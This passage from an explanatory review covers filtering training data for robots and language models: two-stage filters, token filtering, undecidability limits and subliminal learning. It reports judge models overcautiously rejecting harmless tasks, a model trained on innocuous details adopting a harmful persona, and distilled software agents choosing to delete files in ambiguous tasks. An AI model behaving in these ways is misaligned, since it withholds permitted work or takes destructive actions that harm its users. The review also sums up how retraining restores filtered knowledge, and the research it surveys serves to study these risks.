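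Harm can also depend on the order of events. *IS-Bench* (2025) tests household robots on 161 scenarios with 388 risks, many of which arise in the middle of a task. A test that checks only the final state can pass a dangerous run, such as one in which someone walks across a wet floor that is dry by the end. When Cui and colleagues shuffled the earlier images in their longer tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 57.4% to 44.4%. The four weaker models in this experiment scored about the same, which suggests that they had made little use of the order.

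People and institutions have different norms. One machine-written rule in the ASIMOV project prohibited robots from touching door handles without adult supervision. That would severely limit most household robots, although a clinic might want a similar rule. A factory may require robots to stop whenever people are near, while a hospital needs them to work close to patients. Sermanet and colleagues therefore reject a universal constitution and want people to edit the rules for each place.

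### One episode in three settings

An invented kitchen recording shows how these problems combine. A robot arm lifts a kettle, moves it over a bowl, tilts it for four seconds and puts it down. The instruction is "pour the water into the bowl", and the joint positions are identical in all three settings:

| | Kettle | Bowl | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | has just boiled | dry noodles | keep |
| B | has just boiled | a person's hand | remove |
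| C | lukewarm | a person's stiff hand, which they want to soak | keep |

A classifier that receives only the instruction gives all three recordings the same score. An encoder that compares images can probably separate A from B because of the hand, but B and C may look the same unless there is steam. B and C differ in whether somebody switched the kettle on earlier, so if the recording starts after that moment, even an excellent judge model can't reliably tell them apart. Developers could solve this by adding a temperature reading or a longer video to the context c.

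The right label for C also depends on where the robot works. A care home might allow robots to pour water over a resident's hand only when a nurse is present. Its staff would then be right to label C "remove".

### Disagreement between raters and errors of the judge

Researchers often measure agreement between raters with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

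$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P_o is the observed share of agreement and P_e is the share expected by chance, so kappa is one for perfect agreement and zero for agreement no better than chance. When three additional experts labelled 320 of the EmbodiSafety tasks without seeing the official answers, their kappa was high, at 0.84 on single images and 0.81 on series of images. Their majority vote still differed from the official answer in 6% of cases with single images and 8.3% of cases with series. The experts worked with written definitions, and the team had already removed or corrected many doubtful tasks. A more varied group would probably agree less.

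Most benchmarks drop disputed items. Jindal and colleagues had five people rate each injury scene and each video, and discarded items on which too few of them agreed. This makes the answers more reliable, but the published scores then apply only to cases on which people mostly agree. A filter on real data must also classify disputed items, so developers have to decide whether a split vote means "remove", which protects against the harm that a minority saw, or "keep", which preserves more data.

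Judge models add errors of their own. Cui and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade other models' answers, and first compared its grades with those of two human experts. The experts agreed with each other 99% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with their joint verdict about 93% of the time and passed around 5% of the answers that the experts had failed. The weakest judge they tried, Qwen3.8-Flash, passed 12% to 14% of them. If such a model decides what enters a training set, its errors affect what the robot learns. Errors can also come from an earlier step. In AutoRT, the language model worked from a written description of the scene, so it couldn't reject a task because of a person the description left out.

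A judge's errors are often systematic, which makes them more damaging than the same number of random errors. In the live test by Sermanet and colleagues, the model once rejected cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items and it classed the banana as one. It also rejected cutting an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing, which the researchers regarded as a moral question on which people differ. Removing one banana-slicing recording in twenty at random would hardly affect the robot, but a filter that applied the rule about fragile items in this way would remove them all and leave the robot no demonstration of the task to learn from.

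## Keywords first, meaning second: the two-stage filter

A two-stage filter combines a word list, which takes little compute, with a semantic filter, which is more accurate. The word list flags suspect items, and the semantic filter classifies only those. Everything the word list doesn't flag goes straight into the training set.

### Why the cheap test comes first

The filter removes an item only if both stages flag it. The order therefore makes no difference to what goes: running the judge first and the word list second would remove exactly the same items. Only the cost changes. Let p be the share of harmful items in the data, r₁ the recall of the word list, f₁ its false-positive rate (the share of harmless items it flags), and c₁ and c₂ the cost of running the word list and the judge on one item. With the word list first, the judge has to process only the share

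$$q = p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,f_1$$

of the data, and the average cost per item is c₁ + q·c₂. With the judge first, it is at least c₂. String matching costs almost nothing, so if q is 8%, the word list cuts the cost to about a twelfth.

If the two stages make their errors independently of each other, their rates multiply:

$$r = r_1 r_2 \qquad f = f_1 f_2$$

Multiplying the rates of the two stages lowers the false-positive rate, but it also lowers recall. Take again a million items of which 1,000 are harmful. A word list that catches 95% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 8% of the rest flags 950 harmful and 79,920 useful items. A judge with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate then removes 855 of those harmful items and 3,996 of the useful ones.

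| Filter | Harmful items kept | Useful items lost | Items the judge processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list alone | 50 | 79,920 | none |
| Judge alone | 100 | 49,950 | 1,000,000 |
| Word list, then judge | 145 | 3,996 | 80,870 |

Compared with the word list alone, the two filters together keep about 800 more useful items for each additional harmful one they let through. That tradeoff is well worth making if the harmful items are pages of insults, but a developer might prefer to lose the useful items if the harmful ones are recordings of a robot holding out a knife blade-first.

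The second stage cannot recover the 50 harmful items that the word list missed, so developers usually make the first stage oversensitive. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* gives the same reasoning for a filter on conversations with a deployed model. Its first classifier, which uses little compute, can raise more false alarms because a flagged exchange goes to a stronger classifier instead of being refused.

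The assumption that the two filters' errors are independent hardly matters for recall. With the rates above, the pair's recall must lie between 85% and 90%. But its false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 5%, which is up to 49,950 useful items. The rate will be close to 5% if the judge wrongly flags the same harmless items as the word list, for instance because both react to the same alarming words.

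### A filter against dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, published one of the most thorough tests of this design. They wanted language models that know little about biology that could help someone make a weapon. As a safer stand-in they used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about related but harmless knowledge, such as how viral vectors work. Their filter works like this:

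1. A large language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the target topics and then checked each term again. The final list has 6,178 terms, from "phlebovirus" to "bioinformatics".
2. The software flags every document that contains at least two of these terms. This cleared 91.58% of the roughly 410 million documents in the main training set straight away.
3. ModernBERT-Large, a small model that the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scores each flagged document in pieces. If any piece scores above 0.0105, the filter removes the whole document.

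That last threshold is extremely strict, since it removes a document if the classifier gives any part of it a probability of even just over 1% of being on target. With the more usual threshold of 0.5, the two stages removed only 0.94% of the main training set, about a ninth of what the word list flagged.

In a test on labelled documents, the word list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. A first stage needs high recall. The precision figure doesn't apply to the web, because more than a third of the test documents were on the target topics and the list had already flagged the ordinary web pages included in the test.

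The whole filter added 0.83% to the computation needed to train a model, and half of that was used to generate examples for the classifier. Running the classifier on the flagged documents took about 0.25%. Without the word list, the classifier would have had to process about twelve times as many documents, which would have raised the 0.25% to roughly 3%. The saving in computation is modest here because the classifier is small, and it would be far larger with a judge model the size of a modern chatbot.

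### What the filtered models knew

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with a main phase of 500 billion tokens of web text and a final phase of 50 billion tokens with more science and instructions. The "strong filter" removed every document that the word list flagged, 8.42% in the main phase and 9.36% in the final one. The "weak filter" did the same in the main phase but used both stages in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. The team therefore filtered most of the training data for the project's two best-known models with the word list alone. For another model, it used both stages throughout.

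The table shows the results on the target questions, where guessing gives 25%. In the second test, the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them, which makes guessing harder. The general score is the average of four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Main phase | Final phase | Target, multiple choice | Target, answers rated separately | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
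| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list (strong filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Both stages (weak filter) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

With every filter, models scored at about the level of guessing on the harder test of the target knowledge. Adding the classifier barely raised scores on the target questions, even though it returned nearly half of the flagged documents to the training data in the final phase. Most of the returned documents therefore probably contained little of the target knowledge.

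The apparent gain in general ability is less convincing, because it comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. On the other three tests, the model with the weak filter scored about the same as the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues also tested high-school and college biology, which a filter against dangerous virology might easily damage, and found no notable loss.

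The filter still removed a lot of harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues themselves think that its false-positive rate is probably high, although University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* described it as removing "only the relevant materials". They found that both stages had flagged an article on a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. The pandemic articles are an example of errors that are not independent. These articles contain words from the list, and the classifier, trained mainly on scientific papers and texts derived from them, failed to recognise the articles as harmless.

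### When a second stage makes the filter worse

A two-stage filter doesn't always work better than a single classifier. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Anthropic on removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. The team first compared several classifiers on artificial documents, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules scored 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the obvious plan was to have the small model flag documents and Sonnet check them.

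The researchers then trained language models on the filtered data. Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%, without a significant drop on any test of harmless abilities. When Sonnet was the second stage, accuracy on the dangerous questions was slightly higher than the unfiltered model's.

Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differed too much from the artificial ones on which Sonnet had done so well, and that a definition of harm may be easier to learn from examples than from a prompt. The second stage's recall, r₂, was probably far lower on real data than in the test. If the judge has low recall, harmful documents that the first stage correctly flagged return to the training data. Developers should therefore measure the second stage on items the first stage has flagged in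 their own data, since it will judge only those.

The team also tried the opposite combination, which removes a document if either the classifier or a list of dangerous names flags it. This can only raise recall, but at the rates in the earlier example it would remove about 126,000 useful items. In the experiment it brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents containing those names.

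### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues tested how easily an attacker could restore the missing knowledge. They trained their finished models on 24,453 papers about the target topics, in two passes totaling about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models protected by "circuit breaking", which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. Even further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breaking, while the filtered models learned nothing about the target topics from it.

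The likely reason is that methods applied after training tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it, so a little more training uncovers it. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject from the beginning. But the attack used only 305 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The researchers expect good training material to be the bigger obstacle, because the WMDP data and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

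A newer test found much lower resistance. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data of models with up to 1.03 billion parameters. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered one. The largest model needed 0.10 million tokens.

The two results are compatible, because predicting the next word of a medical paper depends a lot on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up quickly, while WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of specific facts. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the attacker's settings to minimise the number of tokens. Still, the resistance to 300 million tokens was measured with one test and one attack, and a different attack may need far fewer tokens.

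Glarou and Jaggi raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens by using some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting those documents. O'Brien and colleagues tried a related method, rewriting the papers on the target topics to include false information and adding them to the training data, but this didn't improve on filtering and often increased the model's score on the target questions.

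Putting the missing knowledge in the prompt also restores it, without any training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the right summary, because they could read and use facts they had not learned in training. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed even when the prompt contained the answer, so the two methods complement each other. Further training combined with the summary in the prompt defeated every defence the team tried.

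### Which harms filtering suits

Filtering seems to work worse against toxic language than against dangerous biology. Maini et al. and Li et al. removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and both found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers, even after safety training. They suspected that a model has to be able to recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien et al. tested some of Maini's models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist further training better than the unfiltered ones.

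They explain this by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Knowledge of how to modify a virus is precise and comes from a few documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A propensity, such as being rude or complying with any request, needs no precise information, and a model can acquire it from many kinds of text. They present this as a hypothesis based on comparing experiments that differed in many other ways, though it fits the results so far.

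Some developers nevertheless filter for propensities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to keep a language model from reading about AI systems that turn against people, in case it imitated them. The researchers designed a word list to catch all 230 labelled examples of such text while removing less than 10% of the training data. The terms that triggered it most often included "machine learning" and "neural networks", so it also removed many ordinary technical articles. Because the researchers built the list around those 230 examples, catching all of them doesn't show how many others it misses.

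### Removing tokens instead of documents

To remove one paragraph about the plague from a history of Venice, a document filter has to discard the whole book. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the unwanted words. Like Glarou and Jaggi after them, they used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, the field closest to medicine. There is reason to expect that small fragments matter, because the early language model GPT-2 picked up some French from occasional quotations in English pages.

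Their classifier decides for each token x_t whether it is medical, using the text on both sides, since "virus" can also refer to a computer. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where m_t is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others. The researchers call this loss masking. The model still receives the medical words as context for later ones, but training never rewards it for predicting them. In a stricter version, called removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model doesn't receive it at all.

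The researchers trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. If a filtered model trained with compute C predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with C′, the slowdown is C/C′. For the largest models, it was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

These slowdowns correspond to smaller differences in prediction error, because language models improve slowly as computing power grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the error falls with the twentieth root of computing power. A 30-fold slowdown then raises the error by about 19%, and a 7,000-fold slowdown raises it by about 56%. That is still a large difference, and it showed up in other tests too. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to guessing. The models with token filtering answered open questions with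 nonsense such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of both methods so that they removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Whenever the two methods suppressed medicine equally well, token filtering left the model better at predicting biology papers. However, it slightly reduced scores on biology questions, though not on other subjects.

The advantage is less obvious in the results of Glarou and Jaggi, who measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answers in exams. In their largest models, document filtering raised the error by 1.27 on medical questions and 0.44 on biology questions, while token filtering raised it by 3.04 and 1.01. The increase for biology was about a third of the increase for medicine in both cases. The comparison doesn't show what would happen at equal strength, because token filtering was much stronger, but it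 suggests that filtering also harms performance on the neighbouring subject.

Both methods became more effective as the models grew, but nobody knows how far this trend continues. Rathi and Radford think very large models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses. Their largest model is hundreds of times smaller than some that companies released in 2026.

Even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and when the researchers flipped some of its decisions at random, a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. One remedy is to lower the threshold so that the filter removes almost all medical text, along with some harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains, although very strict filters made models worse at everything. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole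 sentences or documents were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject removed from its training data. They trained models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. Models with token filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. Models with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think that a model with token filtering learns to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than recognising harm. Consistent with this, models with token filtering were poor at telling one removed subject from another, such as neurology from infectious diseases.

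### What developers disclose in 2026

Companies say much less about their filters than these researchers do. O'Brien and colleagues looked at leading developers' reports in 2025 and found that several mentioned filtering out harmful content, but none explained exactly what had been removed, how, how much, or how well the filtering had worked. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a system card from June 2026, mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Developers now also publish summaries of their training data under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, dated 2 September 2026, covers the types and quantities of data for that model and its later releases.

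Most filters are probably simpler than the ones in this section. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers of language models rely on simple rules, such as lists of blocked web addresses and swear words, which remove only a small amount of harmful content.

According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data before training Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model whose weights anyone can download. It plans to add filters for specific harms in future models. Beam correctly answered 52% of the text questions in a test of practical virology, compared with 21.1% for human experts. Reflection AI rates the added risk as limited because comparable open models have similar knowledge.

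Beam's protection against misuse therefore comes mainly from later training. After that training, it refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's own tests. Further training has often undone this kind of protection in other open models.

Developers have one good reason to keep their keyword lists secret. A list of the 6,000 terms most typical of real weapons research would help people who want to misuse that research find it. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a post by one of the organisations behind the biology experiment, explains that the team could be fairly open because the knowledge it targeted was only a harmless substitute. Developers could still publish how much data they removed and what share of a sample of it turned out to be harmless.

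### What carries over to robots

None of these experiments trained a robot, but some of the results probably apply to vision-language-action models. These models are built by training a base model further on robot data, which is harmless, like the Wikipedia articles in the biology experiment. If that experiment's result holds for robot data, the robot would still lack knowledge that its base model never learned, but training it on a task such as folding laundry might undo a protection such as circuit breaking.

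The experiment with answers in the prompt raises a concern about robots, because camera images and instructions can give them new information at any moment. A cleaning robot whose training data contained nothing about mixing bleach and ammonia can still mix them if a user tells it to pour one bottle into the other. It might also read the names on the bottles or copy a person it has watched.

Information supplied later can also repair some of the damage a filter does. A warning on a label could replace one that the filter removed, if the robot reads the label and acts on it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive knowledge only when it works for trusted users. A hospital could do this with a robot that handles medicines.

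The distinction between knowledge and propensities is less encouraging. If the hypothesis is right, filtering would work better against dangerous knowledge, such as recipes for poison, than against careless habits. A robot that moves too fast near people or doesn't wait for them has such a habit, and it could have picked it up from thousands of demonstrations that each look acceptable.

The cost of filtering differs too. The judge in the worked example had to process 80,870 items, and the whole DROID collection is not much larger, so a developer can afford to have a model judge every item and needs no first stage. Web text and tens of thousands of hours of video are far more expensive to judge in full, so a first stage is useful there.

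When robot developers need a first stage, rules about movement are a poor choice because they miss dangers such as a pan of hot oil beside a toddler. If the rules flag only a fifth of the dangerous recordings, the two stages together can't have a recall above 20%, however good the second-stage judge is. A better first stage would be a detector that takes little compute and flags every clip with a person close to a blade, a flame or a hot liquid. It would be oversensitive, as a first stage should be, and would send the judge the right clips.

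Token filtering has a fairly direct counterpart in behaviour cloning, where a developer can drop single moments from the training loss instead of a whole demonstration. Suppose a two-minute demonstration, recorded at 30 frames a second, contains one dangerous second, and the policy always predicts the next second of movement. The developer has to drop the loss terms for the 30 frames in the dangerous second and for the 29 frames before it, because their predictions include part of it. In total, 59 of the 3,600 frames are dropped.

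It is unclear what the robot will then do in a situation like the one in the second the filter removed. The language models that were never trained on medical text still answered medical questions, and a robot's policy likewise produces some movement for every image it receives. A robot that never saw the bad example may still do something dangerous unless it has also learned when to stop.

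## Why a filter on meaning cannot be complete

Better judge models and more labelled data would probably make semantic filters more accurate, but three arguments suggest that some errors would remain. The case for filtering assumes that a filter can recognise harmful items one by one, and that removing them prevents the harmful behaviour. A theorem about computer programs challenges the first assumption. In some experiments, language models learned things that no single training item contained, which challenges both assumptions.

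### The argument from undecidability

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argued that no procedure can detect every text with a forbidden meaning. They were writing about the texts that a language model receives and produces:

1. Some texts are computer programs, or instructions that work like programs.
2. Whether such a text is harmful depends on what the program does when it runs.
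3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.
4. A filter that classified every text correctly would be such an algorithm, so it cannot exist.

The theorem rests on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops on a given input. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) gives the standard proof that no algorithm solves it. If an algorithm A did, someone could write a program A′ that takes any program B and uses A to check whether B stops when given its own text. A′ then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When A′ is given its own text, A is wrong in both cases, because A′ stops only if A answered that it doesn't, and runs forever only if A answered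 that it stops.

A program that runs a harmless calculation B on an input y and then swings a robot arm at full speed is dangerous if and only if B stops. A perfect detector of dangerous programs would therefore solve the halting problem.

In a thought experiment by Englert and colleagues, a robot guard must decide whether to release an engineer who has written the software for a railway switch. The robot should release the engineer only if the software never sends a train onto a track where people are working. Although the robot has the complete source code and everything happens predictably, no algorithm can always make the right choice, even if the engineer truthfully promises that the software always finishes quickly. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) concludes that anyone who presents a program checker's guarantees as total is making a false claim.

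The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers and texts, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, because computer memory and text length are limited. In principle, a huge table could list the right verdict for every possible text. They therefore add an argument that also covers short texts. If a user and a model share a secret code, a harmless-looking answer may be a harmful one in disguise. A filter without the code can't distinguish the two, so it has to allow everything or nothing. This is a weaker objection to filters than it sounds, because it counts any text as harmful if someone might have agreed on a harmful code for it, even a shopping list.

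### Does the argument hold for training data?

The theorem doesn't apply to most robot data. A recording of an arm pushing a pan across a stove shows a movement that is already over, so judging it requires good perception and knowledge of people's norms, not a prediction about a calculation that might never end. The theorem applies more directly to computer code in the web text used to train a vision-language-action model. Even there, the developer is mainly concerned with what the policy learns from the code, which may differ from what the code would do when run.

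What finally matters about a training item x is the difference it makes to the policy. If H(D) is the harm done by a policy trained on the dataset D, the item's contribution is

$$\Delta(x) = H(D) - H(D \setminus \{x\})$$

Training ends after a fixed number of steps, so a developer could in principle compute Δ(x) by training once with x and once without it. But doing this for each of DROID's 95,000 episodes would take 95,000 extra training runs, and the developer would still have to test every resulting policy in all the situations that a robot might meet. Removing one item at a time would also miss groups of items that do harm only together. A practical filter therefore has to estimate Δ(x) without training the policy, and that estimate remains uncertain however well the filter interprets recordings.

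*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) comes closest to a formal version of this problem. It uses a tool from cryptography to prove that, for some language models, no filter that runs faster than the model can detect all harmful prompts. The models in the proof are contrived, and the theorem is about prompts, not training data. The result makes it plausible, but does not prove, that a filter that uses much less compute than training can't predict everything that training will produce.

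### Rejecting whatever the filter cannot clear

A filter doesn't have to be right about everything. Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that always tells harmful items from harmless ones, but it allows one that never keeps a harmful item and sometimes removes harmless ones. A filter that removes everything meets this standard, and a more useful one keeps only the items it can show to be harmless.

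Glukhov and colleagues describe such a design for an email assistant. The assistant may use only templates that its developers have checked in advance, such as a meeting request with blanks for the names and the date. However, the filter also rejects many safe texts.

A robot developer could similarly keep only demonstrations with approved objects, at low speed, in a workspace that nobody enters. Suppose again that 1,000 of a million items are harmful, and that the filter clears 70% of the harmless items and none of the harmful ones. It would then remove 299,700 useful items, including every demonstration near people, so the robot would never learn to hand someone a cup or to wait for a hand to move away. Claude Opus 5.5 was overcautious in much the same way in the tests by Cui and colleagues.

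The reply therefore works against undecidability, but it produces false positives and its guarantee covers only single items. Glukhov and colleagues mention a loophole that Isaac Asimov found in his own laws of robotics. Several robots each do something that seems innocent to them, and their combined actions poison a person. Checking each robot's action separately would not have prevented the murder.

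### Facts that no single document states

A model can also learn something from a combination of training items that none of them contains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could recover a fact after every statement of it had been removed from the training data. They trained GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those of 2026, on the distances and directions between well-known cities and Paris, which the training documents called only "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added noise to the distances. When they asked the trained model which city this was, which country it was in and what people ate there, it did consistently better than a baseline that allowed for guessing.

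The argument against filtering goes like this:

1. Let z be a dangerous fact. Each document dᵢ fits many possible values of z, so a filter that judges documents singly has no reason to remove it.
2. Together, the documents fit only one value well:

$$p(z \mid d_1,\dots,d_n) \;\propto\; p(z)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(d_i \mid z)$$

3. Training rewards the model for predicting the documents, and a model that has worked out z predicts them better.
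4. The model can therefore learn z and use it for other purposes.

Weak evidence adds up quickly. In another of the team's tasks, the model learned from single tosses of a coin that landed heads 70% of the time. One head is only 1.4 times as likely with this coin as with a fair one, but 70 heads in 100 tosses is about 3,700 times as likely.

A judge model might miss such cases even if it read many documents at once. The researchers tested something similar by putting up to 200 relevant documents in GPT-3.5's prompt. It did worse than the models trained on such documents, and it essentially failed on the city and coin tasks. However, it had to answer without reasoning step by step, and today's models would probably do much better.

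The experiment shows that this kind of inference is possible but doesn't show that it is common. The models were unreliable, especially smaller ones learning complicated structures, and the city task used about 5,000 examples for each hidden place. The biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues is evidence against such inference, because their filtered models apparently did not piece together the removed knowledge from the ordinary science in their training data, although much larger models may infer more.

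Later work found a similar effect on behaviour. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it then behaved in other conversations as if it were living in the 19th century. They also trained a model on 90 harmless details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, none of which identified him. The model adopted his persona and became harmful on unrelated subjects.

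A robot could pick up a bad habit in the same way. Suppose the people recording demonstrations always put cups down 3 cm from the edge of the table, because the arm reaches that spot most easily. No cup falls, so a filter that checks each demonstration separately keeps them all. The trained policy aims for the same spot but is less precise, so some cups fall and spill hot tea. A developer could find the problem by plotting the cup positions for the whole dataset, but only if they thought to check them.

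### Traits without visible content

With a map and enough patience, a person could have worked out City 50337 from the documents. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in July 2025, a reader finds nothing to work with. The basic experiment has these steps:

1. Researchers give a language model, the teacher, a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers.
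3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining answers.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names the owl more often than before.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, note that the effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or reasoning steps. It works mainly when teacher and student start from the same base model. The reason is clearest in an idealised case that Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, sets out. Let the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ, and let the student learn to match the teacher's outputs on some inputs x. If J(x) is the matrix that describes how the outputs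 respond to the parameters, the student's first training step d satisfies

$$d \cdot \Delta \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\|J(x)\,\Delta\|^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

up to a positive constant. The step goes towards the teacher or sideways, but never away from it, whatever the inputs are about. Since Δ is the change that gave the teacher its trait, a student that moves along Δ tends to acquire the trait too. A student that starts from a different model has no such guarantee.

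In language models, Blank and colleagues traced most of the effect to a single direction. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activations in a nearly constant way, and training a student on numbers the teacher writes gives the student a similar shift. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. A single direction can't be the whole explanation, however, because *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a student that learned to count letters from unrelated data and reached 59.8% accuracy, whereas the best single shift raised accuracy only from 27.3% to 48.8%.

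The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, and not when they trained all the model's own parameters. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instruction before a conversation, differed between training and testing. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt from its training, and in 12.9% with an empty one. Most demonstrations have also needed tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

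However, a shared base model isn't always necessary. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which Draganov and colleagues passed biases between different families of models. The teacher models wrote ordinary short answers, and the team removed every explicit mention of the bias. None of the defences they tested reliably found or removed the bias, even when the defender knew what to look for.

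Madl also tested whether masking a word keeps a student from learning to prefer it. He excluded a company's name from the training loss, much as token filtering does with medical words. The student's probability for such names still rose to 0.40 on average, because words with similar internal representations carried the preference. His students learned from a biased teacher's outputs, so the result doesn't show that loss masking fails on text written by people.

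Models that process images are affected too. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) trained teachers to prefer pictures of a certain animal or faces with a certain feature, such as a beard. The teachers then counted coloured shapes in drawings and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. The researchers trained students on only the correct answers. Students of biased teachers chose the preferred animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than students of unbiased teachers. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found that a preference acquired from number sequences can change which animals appear in generated images.

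### Software agents that learned to delete

A liking for owls is harmless, and a robot developer worries more about actions. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied software agents, which act by calling tools such as "archive file" or "delete file". Their main experiment went as follows:

1. They trained a teacher, based on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response.
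2. The teacher carried out 400 runs of safe tasks, such as writing reports, for which deletion is never appropriate.
3. A keyword filter with 25 patterns discarded every run that mentioned deleting, removing or anything similar.
4. They trained a student, starting from the same base model, on the runs that were left.
5. They gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could choose between destructive and reversible actions.

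The team repeated the training three times with different random seeds and tested each student five times, for a total of 1,500 trials. The students' first real choice was destructive in 35.5% of these trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained base model.

Some of this difference came from the teacher's style rather than its bias toward deletion. The teacher wrote short plans that committed to an action immediately, and a student that copies this style has less opportunity to choose something milder. The researchers therefore trained two control teachers, one on random harmless tasks and one on the same 150 tasks with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one. They also built a second test in which the agent had up to eight turns, could investigate before acting, and dealt with the results of its actions.

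| Model tested | Destructive first choice, single turn | Destructive first choice, several turns | Episodes that ended in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The several-turn test gives the better evidence. Both control students stayed close to the base model in their first choices, while the deleting teacher's student was 20 percentage points above the closer control, so something specific to the teacher's habit had passed through the filter.

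The team then added a semantic filter. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-14B, checked the runs for any hint of getting rid of something and was told to flag doubtful cases. In a small trial, it had flagged all five destructive plans that contained no listed keywords and kept all three harmless ones. It found only one more run to remove, and the students' average rose from 35.5% to 41.8%.

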